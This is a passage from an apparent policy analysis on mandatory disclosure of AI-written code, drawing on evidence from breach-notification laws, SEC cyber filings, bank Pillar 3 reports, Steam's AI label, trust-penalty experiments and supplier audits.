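The second row is some of the better evidence for sending disclosures to regulators as well as customers. Kesari points out that regulators can investigate a breach and recover money for the people it harmed. The last row is a reason not to disclose everything. Customers who receive many notices about harmless breaches may stop reading them, and a bank's customers could react the same way to many notices about AI-written code.

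Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed the laws, and no fall in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term. The breach counts could hide a real improvement, because notification laws reveal breaches that firms would previously have kept quiet. The finding on misuse is harder to reconcile with Kesari's results, and economists haven't settled the disagreement.

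There is also little sign that customers punish a firm after a breach. In September 2014 Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement shops, admitted that criminals had stolen the numbers of 56 million payment cards. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) uses records of debit card sales at 302 of the chain's shops over 20 weeks. It compares the 188 shops within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, with the 114 that were farther away. If angry customers were leaving, sales should have fallen more at the shops near a Lowe's, but the paper found no such difference.

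The study's conclusion that breach laws may be ineffective goes further than its data allow. The sales estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with a fall of about 16% at Home Depot shops near a Lowe's. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison between shops would also miss any drop in customers that was equal across all of them. Still, if the theft of 56 million card numbers didn't visibly drive customers to a competitor three miles away, disclosing that AI wrote 60% of a shop's checkout software probably wouldn't either.

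Firms may respond to disclosure laws even if customers don't. In *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, Ashraf and Sunder (2023) found that investors demanded lower returns on shares, on average, after states passed breach disclosure laws, which suggests that investors considered companies less risky. Ashraf and Sunder attribute this to managers taking real steps to reduce their firms' exposure to attacks.

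A breach notice is fairly easy to check, at least when outsiders discover the breach. The journalist Brian Krebs, for example, reported Home Depot's breach before the company did. Notices are hard to compare because each describes a different event. Customers can still act on them by cancelling a card, but someone who learns that AI-written code contributed to their bank's outage has no equivalent step. Another company using the same coding agent might be able to act on that information. Amazon's Kiro customers, for instance, could have checked their permissions if they had known to.

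### The 2023 rule on cyber incidents

Since December 2023, the SEC has required companies listed in the United States to report material cyber incidents on Form 8-K. Strauss and colleagues model their proposed AI incident report on this rule, which they credit with making disclosure faster and more comparable.

*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, found that companies disclosed breaches far sooner under the rule than before it, measured from when they discovered them. But their first filings were shorter and less specific, though follow-up filings became more common. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) describes early filers who gave only general information and hedged about whether the incident was material. Some filed under the new item even though their incident didn't meet the threshold,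 which led SEC staff to issue guidance in May 2024.

The rule also requires each company to describe each year how it manages cyber risk. Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined 3,440 of these descriptions from 2024, measuring their length, repetition and detail. Quality varied mainly with the company's size and financial performance. An investor comparing two descriptions may therefore learn more about the companies' legal resources than about their security.

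Investors react to incident reports, at least for small companies. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) tracked share prices after 54 filings by 36 companies. Shares fell by an average of 3.1% from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.5%, while those in larger companies rose by 0.4%. Block didn't subtract overall market movement, so some of these changes could be unrelated to the incidents.

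Earlier data are less clear. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant effect on share prices across the market after correcting for known biases in this kind of study. The University of Washington thesis found a stronger reaction to 8-K filings than to other breach disclosures, even for incidents of similar severity. This may be because investors find a standard form in a familiar place easier to use.

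Investors can act on the filings in seconds by selling their shares. The filings are harder to check, because each company decides for itself what is material, and harder to compare, because each describes incidents in its own words. A question about AI-written code on the same form would have the same weaknesses. If Block's figures are roughly right, it would also put little pressure on the large banks and technology companies that run most critical software.

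In April 2026, five trade associations for banks and securities firms asked the SEC to abolish or greatly narrow its cyber disclosure requirements. According to freewritings.law (2026), they argue that the yearly description gives too much weight to one risk. They would presumably object even more to a separate item on AI-written code, which is a narrower risk than cyberattacks. An earlier petition, summarised by LexBlog, claimed that public reports of incidents conflict with the confidential reports that companies make to protect critical infrastructure. That is a fair objection to immediate publication, but it doesn't apply to a failure report sent only to a supervisor.

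### Banks' public risk reports

Banking has the longest experience of using disclosure to control risk. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has required banks to publish regular reports on their capital and risks since the 2000s. This requirement, called Pillar 3, is meant to create market discipline, meaning pressure from investors and customers who act on what they learn.

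These reports are easier to check than most because supervisors can inspect the figures behind them, but they have been much harder to compare. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 international banking groups rated the risk of the same borrowers. It found that differences in the banks' methods could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction. Two years later it introduced fixed templates for many of the tables, and conceded that the old reports had failed to help markets identify banks' risks early. If banks can't easily produce comparable figures for capital, which supervisors have defined in great detail, it would take a lot of work for firms to produce comparable figures for the share of software that AI writes.

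Acting on the reports is also difficult, and people may do it too late. Silicon Valley Bank's accounts for 2022 showed that bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value. That was nearly as much as its shareholders' equity, and the bank had published a similar figure the previous autumn. Most depositors did nothing until 9 March 2023, when they withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed. The figures came from ordinary accounts rather than a Pillar 3 report, but the danger is the same. A bank that publicly disclosed a serious weakness in its AI-written payments code might see no reaction for months and then a panic, whereas a supervisor told in confidence could have the code repaired first.

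### Steam's AI label

The closest thing to a public label for AI-written code has been on video games. Since 2024 Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI, and it displays their answers on the game's page. Valve's original form listed code alongside art and sound, so developers who had used a coding assistant were supposed to declare it.

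In January 2026 Valve rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules* reports that developers need not disclose "code helpers" and similar tools. They must still declare AI-generated content in the game, on its store page or in its marketing, and anything AI generates during play. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* (2026) adds that developers whose games generate content during play must also explain how they prevent the AI from producing illegal content. In the new wording, quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, Valve acknowledges that many development environments now have AI tools built in and says that efficiency gains from them are "not the focus of this section".

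Valve's decision makes sense for games. Players can see AI-generated art and may dislike it, but AI-written code is invisible to them unless the game crashes. The decision also fits the objection that a label loses its value once nearly every product has to carry it. But Valve was deciding what matters to game buyers, and its reasoning doesn't settle what a hospital needs to know about an infusion pump.

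Even the narrower label causes confusion. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* describes an angry reaction to the AI disclosure on the remake's Steam page. The developer replied that everything in the finished game would be "human-crafted". If so, the new rules probably didn't require the disclosure that provoked the reaction. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to disclose as little as the rules allow.

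### The trust penalty

Experiments suggest that people often lose trust in those who disclose using AI. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested what happens when people admit to using AI at work. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to Verdict, and found that disclosure reduced trust in nearly every setting. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

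Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a feeling that using AI isn't a legitimate way to do the job. Trust fell even when the disclosure was worded more softly or was compulsory. It also fell among people who often used AI themselves, so software engineers and bank technology managers may react the same way.

The trust penalty may be smaller for critical software. A student expects a professor's personal judgement, and a client pays a designer partly for originality, but few people care whether a bank's payment system reflects its developers' personalities. The experiments measured trust, not whether anyone cancelled a contract. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether the effect will fade as AI becomes more common and perhaps more reliable.

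Measuring how investors react to disclosure of how much of a company's code AI writes would be difficult, because companies usually announce the figure along with other news. Google gave its first figure on an earnings call, when investors were also learning about its profits. Anthropic's prospectus came out before its shares had a public market price, so there was no price change to measure.

Some firms will hide their use of AI if they expect to be penalized for disclosing it. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when someone else exposes AI use than when the user discloses it, but a firm may take that risk. Suppose disclosure lowers customers' trust by 18% and exposure would lower it by 40% (the second figure is invented). The firm then loses less trust on average by hiding its AI use, as long as the chance of exposure is below 45%. An outsider with only a style detector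 would have trouble making the risk that high.

Hiding AI use could also make the software less safe. Engineers who expect trouble for declaring it may use personal chatbot accounts, paste in the code and commit it under their own names. Their reviewers would then no longer know which code AI wrote, although the evidence that this information helps is strongest for reviewers. A disclosure mandate could therefore leave a firm with worse records of AI-written code than it had before.

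### Business buyers

Companies and hospitals buy most critical software under negotiated contracts, so they can do more with a disclosure than a shopper can. Suppose a bank learns that AI agents wrote most of the payment-router component it buys from Calder Payments. The bank can keep Calder as its supplier and ask who reviewed the daily-limit check, require a person to approve future changes to that check, or make Calder pay for any losses a fault causes.

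A business buyer may also be able to check what a supplier says about its AI use. DORA requires EU financial firms to include rights of inspection and audit in their contracts with technology suppliers that support critical or important functions. Suppose Calder hid AI's role in 5% of the changes it labelled as human-written. Checking a random sample of 100 changes with that label against complete tool logs would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one false label. Calder would then do better to disclose its AI use, even if it lost some trust by doing so.

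The theory of voluntary disclosure also fits business purchasing better than consumer shopping. A bank that sends five vendors the same questionnaire will notice a blank answer and can treat it as bad news, while a customer in a games shop may not notice that a label is missing. Buyers must still agree on which answer is better. They agree when the question is "Does a person review every change to the payments component before release?" but not when it is "What share of your code did AI write?" Vendors with thorough reviews would want to answer the question about review, which would make it awkward for the others to stay silent.

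This is a good reason to expect business buyers to behave differently, but it does not prove that they do. A purchasing manager who reads "90% AI-written" on a form may still reject the vendor without asking anything else. The bank could reduce that risk by asking about review and testing first, and about AI only where the answer would change what it checks.

Many buyers of critical software also have much less power than a large bank. A rural hospital may have to accept a standard contract that gives it no right to see the supplier's records, and it may have no staff who could interpret them. It could join other hospitals in demanding a single independent audit, as forty banks might do with Calder. Otherwise, a regulator would have to question the supplier on its behalf.
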